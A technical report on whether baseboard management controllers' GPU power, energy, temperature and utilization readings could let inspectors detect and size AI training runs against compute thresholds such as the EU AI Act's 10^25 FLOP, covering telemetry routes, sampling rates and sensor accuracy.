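# Inferring AI training from out-of-band GPU power and utilization readings

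## Management controllers, training runs and rules on compute

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's main board that monitors and controls the server independently of its operating system. Data-center staff use it to switch machines on and off remotely, install firmware and watch for overheating. On servers built for artificial intelligence, it can also read the power draw and temperature of the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. On some of these machines, it can also read how busy the GPUs are.

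These readings exist for maintenance, but they could also help inspectors check compliance with rules on AI training. Several governments have written or considered rules that apply to AI models whose training runs exceed a certain size, and a large training run keeps thousands of GPUs working for weeks or months. An inspector who could read the management controllers might be able to tell that such a run had taken place and roughly how big it was. How well this would work depends on what the controllers measure, how training appears in those measurements, and who has control of the controllers.

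### The controller and the host

Cloudflare's *How we used OpenBMC to support AI inference on GPUs* (2023) describes the BMC as an embedded microprocessor that sits on most servers and handles remote power management, sensors and a serial console. The server maker Supermicro builds the BMC of its recent machines on a chip with two small Arm cores, and lists GPU monitoring among its functions. The rest of the server, including its main processors and operating system, is the host. A BMC has its own memory and storage and runs on auxiliary power. It therefore starts before the host and keeps responding over the network after the host has shut down, according to a presentation at the security conference Black Hat (2026). NVIDIA lists temperature, power draw and fan speed among the data that the BMCs in its DGX H100 servers collect.

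Whoever runs the server normally runs the BMC too. Many operators use the manufacturer's firmware unmodified, but some install their own. Cloudflare, for example, uses OpenBMC, which is open source, partly because its engineers can audit the code. An operator that can install its own firmware can also change what the controller reports.

A rented cloud is different because two parties share the machine. The provider usually manages the building, hardware, firmware and network, while the customer manages the software and data it puts on top (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). The provider is therefore responsible for the BMC.

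An observer can read a GPU's sensors in two ways. In-band readings pass through software on the host, usually NVML, NVIDIA's library for reading a GPU's power, temperature, clocks, memory and utilization. Out-of-band readings pass through the baseboard management controller (BMC), over a separate set of interfaces. Both may give the same values. The chip designer Arm says that in servers built on its processors, the operating system and the BMC receive identical data. But someone with full control of the host's software can falsify an in-band reading, and would also have to compromise the BMC or the GPU's firmware to falsify an out-of-band one.

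"Out-of-band" therefore means outside the host, and an out-of-band reading can still be within the operator's reach. A current sensor that an inspector clamps around a power cable bypasses both the host and the BMC, so experiments with such sensors provide little direct evidence about what a BMC could do.

### What the GPUs do during training and inference

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical weights, often many billions of them, until its outputs improve. Each cycle starts with a forward pass, in which the model computes predictions for a batch of examples. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which lists the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error. When many GPUs share the job, each has usually processed only part of the batch, so they exchange gradients over the network and combine them. Finally, the optimizer update changes the weights,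 and the next cycle begins.

In large synchronous runs all the GPUs go through this cycle together, and each step waits for the slowest of them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models the cycle as a high-power phase during the forward and backward passes and a lower-power phase while the GPUs exchange gradients. A full cycle often takes about a second. The rate at which it repeats is called the iteration cadence, and much of the work on detecting training from power consists of looking for it.

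Inference is the use of a trained model. It runs only the forward pass, so it computes no gradients and leaves the weights unchanged. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, in a short burst of heavy arithmetic, and then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A busy service handles many users together and adds or drops requests at every step. For this reason, Kimpson and colleagues assume in their model of a data center that inference has no single steady rhythm, but they did not measure this in a real data center.

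The boundary between training and inference is less clear in practice. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller data set, runs the same cycle as the original training. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model by rewarding good answers, alternates between generating text and updating weights, so a single job contains both kinds of work. A rule that counts "training" has to specify how to treat these cases, and a detector has to use the same definition.

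### FLOP and compute thresholds

The size of a training run is usually given in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (The similar-looking "FLOP per second" is a speed, and describes the hardware.) For a known set of machines the total is a product of four terms:

total FLOP = number of GPUs × peak FLOP per second of each × utilization × seconds

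Utilization here means model FLOP utilization, the arithmetic the model needs per second divided by the hardware's peak rate. It is well below one because GPUs spend time waiting for memory and for each other. It differs from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display, which measures only the share of time in which at least one program was running on the chip.

US Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of that size would need around 60,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for 90 days at 34% utilization. The H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. At 34% of that rate, one GPU does about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so about 38,000 would be enough and the estimate of 60,000 looks high. The gap shows how much such estimates depend on the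 assumed peak rate and utilization.

The order also covered cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) puts the reporting threshold for a cluster at 10^20 operations per second together with networking above 100 gigabits per second. That speed corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at their peak rate, which could perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days if they sustained it. The Trump administration rescinded the order in January 2025.

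The European Union's threshold is in force. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. On the same assumptions as before, 3,800 H100s would reach that threshold in 90 days. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026 delayed other duties under the Act but did not change those on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according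 to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The 10^25 threshold may no longer be the right one. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and member governments had urged it to.

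Legislators chose compute as the measure for practical reasons. Large training runs need physical facilities and a lot of electricity, few companies make the chips, and operations can be counted, whereas algorithms and a model's capacity for harm are hard to quantify. Heim and colleagues add that new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, are likely to appear first in models that took a lot of compute to train. Compute is still only a proxy for a model's capacity for harm. Ansari sees a more immediate weakness in the American and European rules, which both rely on figures that companies report themselves. Neither jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking those figures.

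### Proposals for checking

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) made an early detailed proposal for such a check. Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would sample chips and test whether the snapshots matched the records. Supply-chain monitoring would make it hard to stockpile chips secretly. The scheme does not use power readings and requires more from the hardware than any BMC can provide, but inspectors could learn about the training data and methods as well as the quantity of compute.

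Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers should act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, with record keeping as one of their roles, since they already hold much of the relevant data for billing and maintenance. A provider could use that data to attempt workload classification (whether a customer is training a large model, serving one, or doing something else) and compute accounting (how many operations the customer has used). Heim and colleagues suggest power consumption as a partial substitute when the provider has no privileged access to software on the rented machine, but caution that power does not rise in simple proportion to the work done. A BMC suits this case because it can read power without relying on the customer's software.

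*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder case of agreements between rival states. It describes six layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. An inspector has to confirm that the declared work was what the operator says it was and that nothing else ran. Analog sensors help with the second task by giving an estimate of total compute, which can be compared with the sum of the declared jobs. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until much more research is done.

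A BMC does not fit well into any of the six. It is separate from the AI chip, like an external sensor, but it comes with the server, the server's operator controls it, and the GPU readings it reports come from the GPU itself.

Classification and accounting are separate problems, and applying a threshold like the EU's requires both. A company that serves a popular chatbot could use far more than 10^25 FLOP on inference without crossing a threshold that counts only training compute. Conversely, a detector that recognizes the training cycle perfectly would not by itself distinguish a run of 10^24 FLOP from one of 10^26. Accounting has some value alone, as Heim and colleagues note, because a customer's total use is an upper limit on the size of any one job within it. If the total is below the threshold, the jobs don't need to be classified. Whether either result stays correct when someone tries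 to falsify it depends on who is trying.

### The tenant and the operator

A cloud tenant rents machines and controls what runs on them. It can disguise a training run by changing the program, for instance by adding pauses or filler work, probably at some cost in speed. It can also split a run among several accounts or providers so that no single one sees a total above the threshold. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring" in banking, where a customer breaks up a large payment to avoid an automatic report. What the tenant cannot ordinarily do is alter the provider's records, and as long as it has not broken into the BMC, out-of-band readings are among those records. (Break-ins are a real concern: NVIDIA warns that a compromised BMC can be difficult or even impossible to detect.)

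The hardware operator is much harder to guard against than the tenant, because it has every option the tenant has and also controls the BMC, the network that carries the readings and the server room. Shavit calls the party under inspection a "covert adversary", one that will break the rule only if it can still appear to comply, and wants a system that would withstand government hackers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes that both the host and the GPU may be untrustworthy, and looks for signs of use in timing and memory behavior to avoid relying on the vendor's counters. Kimpson and colleagues prefer sensors outside the operator's control for a similar reason.

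The distinction matters most for the largest models, because the companies that train them often own their data centers or have close partnerships with the firms that do. In those cases the provider's account may be unreliable, and an outside verifier has to plan for the possibility that the operator will mislead it.

No published study appears to have tested AI training detection on readings from an actual BMC. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is probably the closest. It used nine signals sampled once a second, including power, temperature and utilization, but read them in-band through NVML. Its results apply to a BMC only to the extent that the BMC delivers the same signals at a similar rate. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used an external probe on a single H200 GPU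 and took ten million samples a second, far more than a management controller collects. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used external current measurements on one H200, with training hidden inside declared inference. The data-center study by Kimpson and colleagues uses simulated power. Heim and colleagues mention that researchers have trained classifiers to recognize supercomputer programs from power draw alone, but sorting scientific programs is a different task from detecting a training run that someone may be trying to hide.

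## How GPU readings reach the management controller

A power reading passes through several chips and programs before anyone outside the server can see it. Any of them can delay, round or average the value, so both the route and the sensor limit what an observer can learn. In current AI servers, a reading usually travels as follows.

1. A sensor on the GPU module measures power, and firmware on the GPU turns the measurement into a number.
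2. A management controller requests that number over a side channel. This is often SMBus, a slow two-wire bus, or one of its relatives I2C and I3C. It can also be PCIe, the fast link between the GPU and the host.
3. If several GPUs share a baseboard, the baseboard often has a controller of its own, which collects readings from all of them.
4. The server's BMC obtains the readings, either from that controller or directly from the GPUs.
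5. The BMC publishes them through Redfish, its standard web interface, and a client fetches them over the management network.

### Two controllers in one server

A board with eight GPUs also holds switches and high-speed links, all of which need monitoring. In *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, Blocker, Bodner and colleagues therefore expect every such board to have its own management controller. They work at NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google, and wrote the specification for the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares hardware designs. In their scheme, the controller offers Redfish over a network connection for general monitoring and answers faster messages over I2C or I3C for values the server needs quickly, such as the temperatures used for cooling.

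NVIDIA's complete servers, sold as DGX and built around a multi-GPU baseboard called HGX, have this division. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* lists firmware for an "HGX BMC" on the DGX H100, and its *Redfish APIs Support* lists the host BMC of the newer DGX B300 separately from the components of the GPU tray. In NVIDIA's examples, a client contacts a single BMC address and finds the GPUs under HGX_Baseboard_0 in the Redfish tree. The readings may therefore depend on the firmware of two controllers.

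The DGX B300 also has an internal network link between the BMC and the host. Once an administrator has configured it, a program on the host can send Redfish requests to the BMC without using the external network. An inspector should not accept readings that arrive this way, because values relayed by a host program are as easy to falsify as NVML readings.

### The SMBus post-box

The older route to an NVIDIA GPU is the SMBus post-box interface, or SMBPBI. In a mailbox interface like this, the controller writes a request code into a register, a small storage location at a fixed address on the device. Firmware on the device carries out the request and leaves the result in a register for the controller to read. The controller has to repeat this exchange for each new value.

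NVIDIA does not appear to have published SMBPBI's command codes, data formats or response times. Its *Collateral References* includes an out-of-band management specification for the H100-generation eight-GPU board and a telemetry catalog for its data-center products. The list points to code repositories for some tools, but for these two documents it gives only a document number on NVOnline, NVIDIA's restricted portal. Without access to the portal, an inspector can't look up the full range of data a BMC can request from an NVIDIA GPU.

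Other manufacturers have been more open. Graphcore, which makes a different kind of AI processor, published the SMBus commands of its cards. Graphcore's *SMBus features* explains that the card cannot alert the server, so the server has to poll it, and that each command has a one-byte code. The card sends some readings in a two-byte format called Linear11, in which

value = Y × 2^N

where Y is a whole number between −1024 and 1023 and N is a whole number between −16 and 15. With so few digits, the format can express a value near 600 only to the nearest whole unit, and one near 1,500 only to the nearest two. That is fine for checking whether a card is overheating, but it would hide a small ripple on top of a large reading. There is no evidence that NVIDIA's post-box uses the same format, and without the specification an outsider cannot rule out a similar loss.

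### MCTP messages and the open driver

The newer route uses the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP). MCTP defines a header for short messages between management chips, containing the addresses of the sender and recipient and a code for the type of content. The header is the same whatever wires carry the message, and Arm lists SMBus, I3C, PCIe, USB and serial lines among the possibilities.

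A message can use a standard format, the Platform Level Data Model (PLDM), which includes descriptions of temperature and power sensors, or it can be a vendor-defined message, whose meaning the manufacturer decides. Blocker and colleagues prefer PLDM, but accept that manufacturers will always have data that the standard does not cover. In their specification, the server's BMC assigns an address to every device soon after power-on, typically before the host's operating system has booted.

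NVIDIA uses vendor-defined messages, and part of the code that handles them is public. In April 2025 one of its engineers, Harshit Aghera, added a driver for NVIDIA GPUs to OpenBMC. According to the OpenBMC log, the message format is an extension of the OCP specification. The driver's first version read only a temperature. It gained power readings on May 8, and energy, voltage and memory temperature readings on May 27.

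The driver first queries each MCTP address to identify the device there. In the OpenBMC source, the reply contains a device type and a number. If the device is a GPU, the driver sets up its sensors and requests their values at regular intervals. It places each value on D-Bus, which programs on the BMC use to share data. The BMC's web server reads the value from D-Bus and presents it in Redfish format.

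The messages are short. In NVIDIA's example for its test tool, the BMC sends a seven-byte "ping" to check that a device is responding. The first two bytes are NVIDIA's vendor number, the third marks the message as a request, and the fourth identifies the message format. The next two select a group of commands and one command within it, and the last gives the length of any data that follows. The reply repeats the vendor number, clears the request mark and adds a few more bytes. To read a temperature, the tool must also supply the sensor number.

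### What a Redfish client receives

The OpenBMC log records a real out-of-band power reading. Aghera installed the firmware on a server with NVIDIA's GB200, which combines NVIDIA GPUs and CPUs, and queried the BMC for the first GPU's power. The BMC returned 27.181 watts, presumably from an idle chip, along with the sensor's name, unit, possible range and status, which was "OK".

The upper end of the range was 4,294,967.295 watts, far more than any GPU draws. It is the largest number of milliwatts that fits into 32 bits. The GPU evidently sends its power as a whole number of milliwatts, so the three decimals come from the format and don't show how accurate the reading is. The energy sensor likewise appears to count millijoules in a 64-bit number. It read 269,947.856 joules in the test.

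An energy counter helps an observer who can't poll often. Dividing the difference between two counter readings by the time between them gives the average power over the whole interval, while separate power readings miss any changes in between.

The power reply did not include the time of the measurement. A client that asks twice in quick succession may get the same number because the power stayed constant or because the BMC has not updated the value. A detector that looks for regular changes in power needs to tell these cases apart.

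Redfish also provides this kind of data through other resources. On B200 and later servers, each GPU has an EnvironmentMetrics resource, which groups its current power, cumulative energy, temperature and power limit. NVIDIA describes the power value as instantaneous. Servers with the older H100 and H200 use the Telemetry Service, which gathers many values into a single report. The power values in that report are averages, but NVIDIA doesn't state the averaging period in its description.

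One report covers all eight GPUs in a server, so an observer of 10,000 GPUs would need 1,250 requests for each round of readings rather than 10,000. In NVIDIA's DGX B300 example, the report also gives a time for every value, but only to the nearest second.

The DGX B300 report also gives power totals that can be compared with the GPU readings. In NVIDIA's sample values, the GPU baseboard draws 736 watts, of which 222 go to fixed components other than the GPUs. That leaves 514 watts, or about 64 per GPU, which is consistent with the individual GPU readings of 63 to 65. However, the BMC may well calculate the fixed components' power by subtracting the GPU readings from the total, in which case the figures would agree even if the GPU readings were wrong.

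Some fields are easy to misread. The "Reading" entry under the power limit contains the limit itself, 700 watts, in NVIDIA's B200 example, but the same entry in its B300 guide contains the GPU's current power draw, 64.388 watts. A program written for the B300 layout and used on the B200 could record a constant 700 watts for a GPU whose power draw was changing. The B300 guide also marks the platform's total energy field "need to review" and gives it the same sample value as total power. An inspector would have to test such fields on a machine with a known workload before relying on them.

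A Redfish client has to log in with an account on the BMC. In NVIDIA's interface, the EnvironmentMetrics resource that reports a GPU's power also accepts commands to change that GPU's power limit, so an operator would probably want to give an inspector a read-only account.

### Polling and streaming

The methods described so far all use polling, in which the client requests data and the BMC responds. The alternative is streaming, in which the client opens a connection once and the BMC sends new data as it arises. Redfish supports streaming through a web technique called server-sent events, which the DGX B300 supports. But Arm describes using server-sent events for alerts, such as fault warnings, and NVIDIA's public guides do not describe a continuous stream of GPU power readings.

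Arm and the firmware company Insyde have built a prototype that avoids much of the problem. The processor takes its own samples at a chosen rate and stores them in memory with timing information. The BMC collects the stored samples as a file and passes it on without interpreting it. A BMC that fetched such a file once a minute could still deliver samples taken many times a second. The prototype ran on simulated hardware and is for Arm server processors, and no public document appears to show a GPU doing the same. Still, it means that slow BMC polling is a feature of present designs that a manufacturer could change.

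### Which quantities are available

The table lists the quantities most relevant to detecting and measuring training. For each, it shows whether public sources document an out-of-band reading, document only an in-band reading, or are unclear. NVLink is NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs.

| Quantity | NVIDIA servers | AMD servers |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Out-of-band: average on H100 and H200, instantaneous on B200 and later | Not established |
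| Energy | Out-of-band on B200 and later | Not established |
| Temperature | Out-of-band on B200 and later | Not established |
| GPU utilization | Only in-band; out-of-band figures cover just the video and JPEG decoders | Not established |
| Memory used | Only in-band | Not established |
| Clocks | Current clock only in-band; default boost clock out-of-band | Not established |
| PCIe traffic | Only in-band | Not established |
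| NVLink traffic | Not established | Not established |

The OCP specification is a partial guide for AMD. It would require power and temperature sensors on any manufacturer's accelerator card that has the hardware for them, but it does not list which products comply. It does not require sensors for GPU utilization or memory used.

The entry for GPU utilization is the most important gap. NVIDIA's *nsmd*, a program that runs on the BMC and gathers data by MCTP, has a category for GPU performance monitoring, and its documented examples are the utilization of the circuits that decode video and JPEG images. These circuits do none of the matrix arithmetic that dominates training, so their utilization has little direct use, but the examples do show that a GPU can send activity counters to a BMC over this route. Blocker and colleagues place a ProcessorMetrics resource beside EnvironmentMetrics for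 each GPU, and a manufacturer could publish utilization there. NVIDIA's restricted telemetry catalog may list more than its public guides do.

Since January 2026, the OpenBMC driver has reported the default boost clock, the speed that the GPU is designed to reach under favorable conditions. This value is fixed for each GPU model, so it does not show how fast the chip is running. The driver also reports the speed, width and error counts of the PCIe links on NVIDIA's ConnectX network cards, but not how much data crosses those links.

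The table leaves out one signal from the same cards, the number of bytes that each Ethernet port of a ConnectX card sends and receives. Aghera added counters for these bytes in October 2025. Large training runs exchange gradients between servers in every cycle, so the growth of these counters might help to distinguish training from inference. No one appears to have published an experiment that tests this with a BMC. The counters would miss any exchange that stays within a group of GPUs connected by NVLink.

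The driver also reports a peak power value for each GPU. This value could reveal a short surge between two ordinary readings, but not when the surge occurred or whether it was repeated.

On the B200 and later, a BMC can also show which workload power profiles are active. These settings adjust a GPU's power behavior for particular kinds of work. The operator chooses them, so they are closer to a declaration than a measurement. A profile that did not fit the declared work would at least give an inspector a reason to ask questions.

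### How often the readings change

Public documents give update intervals for different parts of the route. The OCP specification requires that a BMC be able to read an accelerator card's sensors reliably once a second. For counters, the expected interval is "seconds".

NVIDIA's *nsmd* is faster, updating a group of priority sensors every 150 milliseconds and using the remaining time to read the other sensors in rotation. The documentation does not list the priority sensors, but they probably include power and temperature, because Blocker and colleagues name both as critical, high-frequency data. The program also counts how often a priority round takes longer than 150 milliseconds, so NVIDIA's engineers evidently expected that to happen sometimes.

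One request and its reply come to about 40 bytes, including addresses and checks. Sending them takes nearly 4 milliseconds at the traditional SMBus speed of 100,000 bits per second. Reading one value from each of eight GPUs would therefore take about 30 milliseconds, and reading five values from each would take the full 150 milliseconds. Faster connections such as I3C and USB ease this limit.

*nsmd* uses a one-second interval for the performance-monitoring group. This may not hold on every server, because an undated change by Iwaneczko, *Reverted sensor management by removing GPM sensors and updating logic*, moved the group into the general rotation, where sensors have no guaranteed interval.

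In the open driver, whoever configures the firmware chooses the interval between readings. The OpenBMC configuration has a setting for it in milliseconds, and the driver uses a default if the setting is missing. An inspector would therefore have to ask for the interval on each type of server, or measure it.

The power-management software in the DGX B300 has a reporting period between 1,000 and 2,000. NVIDIA does not give the unit, but neighboring fields with the same values are in milliseconds, so the period is probably one to two seconds.

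These figures determine whether an observer could see the rhythm of a training run's iterations, because that takes more than two readings per cycle. A reading every 150 milliseconds gives six or seven readings per one-second cycle, which is enough in principle. A reading every second gives only one, so the rhythm disappears or shows up as a false, slower one. A ten-second cycle would be visible at either rate.

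The 150-millisecond interval applies only between the GPU and the controller. A Redfish client sees changes no faster than it sends requests, and NVIDIA does not appear to publish a maximum rate for these requests. If a client polls every ten seconds, most of the values *nsmd* collects never leave the server. The GPU's firmware may also average the power before the controller reads it, in which case faster polling adds little.

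### The complaint about proprietary interfaces

In *Towards Improved Power Management in Cloud GPUs*, Patel, Gong and colleagues studied power management from a cloud provider's perspective. They took in-band measurements of 38 programs on three NVIDIA GPUs, including the A100, the predecessor of the H100. They also reviewed the out-of-band options and wrote that GPUs had no standard out-of-band protocol and that proprietary ones such as SMBPBI lacked fine-grained telemetry and power control.

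Cloud providers often assign a whole GPU to a customer's virtual machine, a simulated computer that the customer controls. The provider's software then has no access to the GPU, so the customer can use NVIDIA's in-band tools but the provider has only the readings that the BMC offers. Patel and colleagues list what the in-band tools can read, including utilization, memory use, PCIe traffic and the activity of the GPU's memory.

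The first half of the complaint is now largely out of date for NVIDIA's servers. Redfish and MCTP are industry standards, OpenBMC contains working code for NVIDIA GPUs, and a BMC can set each GPU's power limit on the B200 and later models. But the standardization is incomplete because NVIDIA's GPUs send their readings in vendor-defined messages and the full specifications are restricted.

The complaint about telemetry is still partly valid. Power, energy and temperature are well covered, and the controller may refresh some of them several times a second. But the in-band measurements that best indicate what kind of work a GPU is doing, such as its utilization and memory use, are missing from the public out-of-band documentation. NVIDIA also did not offer a way to monitor the power of each virtual machine separately when several share one GPU. If two customers share a GPU, an observer can't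 attribute a suspicious pattern to either of them from the total power reading alone.

The BMC on a recent NVIDIA server could probably supply power and temperature readings about as often as Rahman and Tajdari's in-band detector sampled them. There is no public evidence that it could do the same for GPU utilization, so either their detector would have to work without utilization readings or NVIDIA would have to confirm that its GPUs can report them out-of-band.

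## What the power, temperature and utilization figures measure

A GPU power reading of 500 watts may cover the last few hundredths of a second or the whole of the last second. It usually refers to the GPU board, but on some products it includes a neighboring processor. The true figure may be about 25 watts higher or lower, because the sensor is accurate only to about 5%.

Most published tests of these sensors read them in-band, through NVIDIA's driver. The sensors are part of the GPU, so a BMC's readings should have the same hardware errors. The readings may be averaged differently, though, because NVIDIA has changed the averaging on some GPUs by releasing a new driver, and a BMC does not use the driver.

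### Power

NVIDIA's server GPUs measure their own current with shunt resistors. A shunt is a very small, known resistance in the supply line. The current through it produces a proportional voltage, which a monitoring chip measures and converts into a power reading.

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, studied how that measurement becomes the number a user sees. They used nvidia-smi, a command-line tool built on NVML, to read more than 70 GPUs while a test program switched each GPU between heavy arithmetic and sleep at controlled intervals. For the cards they could physically reach, they also put a meter between the power supply and the GPU that recorded 5,000 samples a second.

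On the A100 and H100, the power reading changed only every 100 milliseconds. Yang and colleagues tested how much of that time each reading covered by running a load whose cycle was about as long as the update period. An average over the full 100 milliseconds would have stayed halfway between the high and low power levels, but on the A100 the readings swung up and down. The best match was an average over 25 milliseconds, so the readings missed what happened in the other 75. In one example, four runs of the same short program appeared to draw from 80 to 200 watts.

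| GPU and type of reading | New value every | Time covered by each value |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, instantaneous | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, average | 100 ms | 1 s |
| GH200, GPU part | 100 ms | 20 ms |

The gaps matter little when a training cycle lasts a second, because ten short snapshots per cycle still show its shape. They matter more for patterns that repeat about every tenth of a second, since the snapshots may keep landing on the same part of the pattern. The one-second average has no gaps, but it takes a full second to fully reflect a sudden change.

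NVIDIA's documentation gives the accuracy of power readings as ±5 watts. Yang and colleagues found an error of roughly ±5%, or 35 watts on a GPU drawing 700, which they attribute to the tolerance of the resistors. For any one card, the relationship between reported and true power was almost perfectly linear, so changes over time on the same GPU are fairly trustworthy. Comparisons between GPUs are less reliable, because one card may read high and another low. Across thousands of GPUs these errors may largely cancel, though a bias shared by a whole batch of cards would not. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) relies on the 5% figure for data-center planning.

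The readings also differ in which hardware they cover. The GH200 combines a GPU and a CPU in one package, and Yang and colleagues found that its "instantaneous GPU power" rose when only the CPU was working, so an observer could mistake CPU work for GPU work. ESAIL, an energy-efficiency laboratory in Heidelberg, found that the in-band reading on an AMD consumer card was about 20 watts below an external measurement of the whole board. Over a training run, the difference in energy was 11.7% for one small image model and 15.9% for another. ESAIL attributes the gap to losses in the board's voltage regulators, which the chip's reading leaves out. AMD's server GPUs may behave differently.

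The GH200 was the newest product Yang and colleagues tested, so the averaging windows in the table may not apply to the B200 and its successors. Checking this would require repeating the tests on those GPUs, ideally through the BMC as well as the driver. Two later papers, *PowerSensor3* (2025) and *Kareus* (2026), also put the refresh interval of NVIDIA's readings at about 100 milliseconds. If the sensor on a B200 refreshes every 100 milliseconds, a BMC that polls it every 150 milliseconds will miss every third value.

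Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values involved and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator can change. Even a perfect power reading would therefore not show how much arithmetic a chip had done.

### Energy

Energy is power added up over time. An observer who has only power readings can estimate it with the trapezoidal rule, which takes the average of each pair of neighboring readings and multiplies it by the time between them:

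E ≈ Σ ½ (Pᵢ₋₁ + Pᵢ) × (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁)

*Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) used this method with in-band readings, taken ten times a second on one machine and once a second on another. The method assumes that power changes linearly between readings, so it misses any dip or surge between them.

An energy counter adds up energy use inside the device, at the device's own rate, so gaps between an observer's readings matter much less. For this reason, *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses NVML's counter as its main measure and one-second power averages only as a diagnostic. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) also uses the counter where a GPU has one, and sampled power otherwise. In its experiments, data-center GPUs, including Blackwell server cards, had the counter, but workstation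 and consumer models did not.

The clearest measurement of the difference comes from actual BMCs, although in servers without GPUs. Hackenberg, Ilsche and colleagues (2014) studied a 270-server cluster at TU Dresden in *HDEEM*. The cluster's accounting software collected an instantaneous power reading from each BMC every three seconds and used these to calculate each job's energy. The result was wrong by up to 49% when the load alternated between high and low power at an unfavorable rhythm. The team then recalibrated the sensors and changed the BMC firmware so that the controller added up its own, more frequent readings and timestamped each total. After these changes, the total for 12 servers running ordinary programs was within 0.5% of a precision meter. Single servers were still off by up to 2.6% at full load and 6.3% when idle, because a counter adds up the sensor's errors along with the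 power.

The same cluster's server power readings were rounded to steps of 3 watts, or 7 watts on servers with GPUs, because its BMCs used IPMI. This management standard is older than Redfish and, unlike Redfish, limits each sensor reading to one byte, which allows only 256 different values.

Yang and colleagues tested only power readings, so it is not clear whether NVIDIA's energy counter includes the 75 milliseconds that those readings miss. The counter can also reset. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, the documentation for a server-monitoring tool, describes the in-band version as the energy used since the last driver reload. An observer who relies on a counter should therefore read it often enough to notice a reset and find out what resets the version that the BMC reports.

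### GPU utilization

GPU utilization is the percentage of time during which at least one program, or kernel, was running, however little of the GPU it used. The server version of the H100 has 132 processor blocks (streaming multiprocessors), and a kernel that runs constantly on just one of them produces a reading of 100%.

Yang and colleagues' test program set different power levels by running the same kernel on 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of a GPU's processor blocks. The levels were easy to tell apart in the power readings, but the utilization counter would, by its definition, have shown 100% for all of them.

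A kernel can also occupy the whole GPU but do little arithmetic because it is waiting for data from memory. In training, the software that exchanges gradients between GPUs usually runs as a kernel too. Utilization can therefore stay at 100% through both phases of the training cycle while power rises and falls. The counter also doesn't identify which kernel is running. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a program the company's engineers wrote to keep power steady by filling pauses in training with small calculations. It notes that standard readings make it hard to tell whether a GPU is busy with the training or with the filler.

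A low utilization reading is more informative than a high one. A GPU at 0% for an hour did no training in that hour, provided the reading is genuine, but a GPU at 100% may have been running almost any workload.

Other counters come closer to measuring arithmetic. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, use the activity of the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices and perform nearly all the arithmetic in modern AI. They multiply the share of clock cycles in which these circuits are active by the GPU's clock speed relative to its maximum:

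share of peak arithmetic ≈ tensor activity × (current clock / maximum clock)

If the tensor cores are active in half of all cycles and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, the GPU is doing about 40% of the arithmetic it could. The clock reading is noisier than the tensor activity reading. The hardware averages tensor activity over the whole collection period but reports the clock at a single moment, and the clock can change by hundreds of megahertz several times a second.

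Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA reviewed a group of the company's clusters and found that training jobs averaged only about 20% model FLOP utilization over two weeks. An observer who took "100% utilization" to mean that a GPU was doing arithmetic at its peak rate could therefore overestimate the rate by a factor of five. Tensor activity is measured in-band, and NVIDIA's public documents do not show a BMC reporting it.

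"Memory utilization" can be misread in a similar way. In Omnia's list, it is the share of time the memory controller was active. The amount of memory that programs have reserved is a separate figure.

### Temperature

A GPU's temperature follows its power with a delay, because the chip and its heat sink take time to warm up and cool down. The simplest physical model of this is a first-order equation:

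C × dT/dt = P − (T − T₀) / R

P is the power, T the GPU's temperature and T₀ the temperature of the cooling air or water. C is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the GPU by one degree. R is the thermal resistance, the number of degrees the GPU settles above the coolant per watt. The right-hand side is the heat produced minus the heat carried away, and any surplus raises the temperature.

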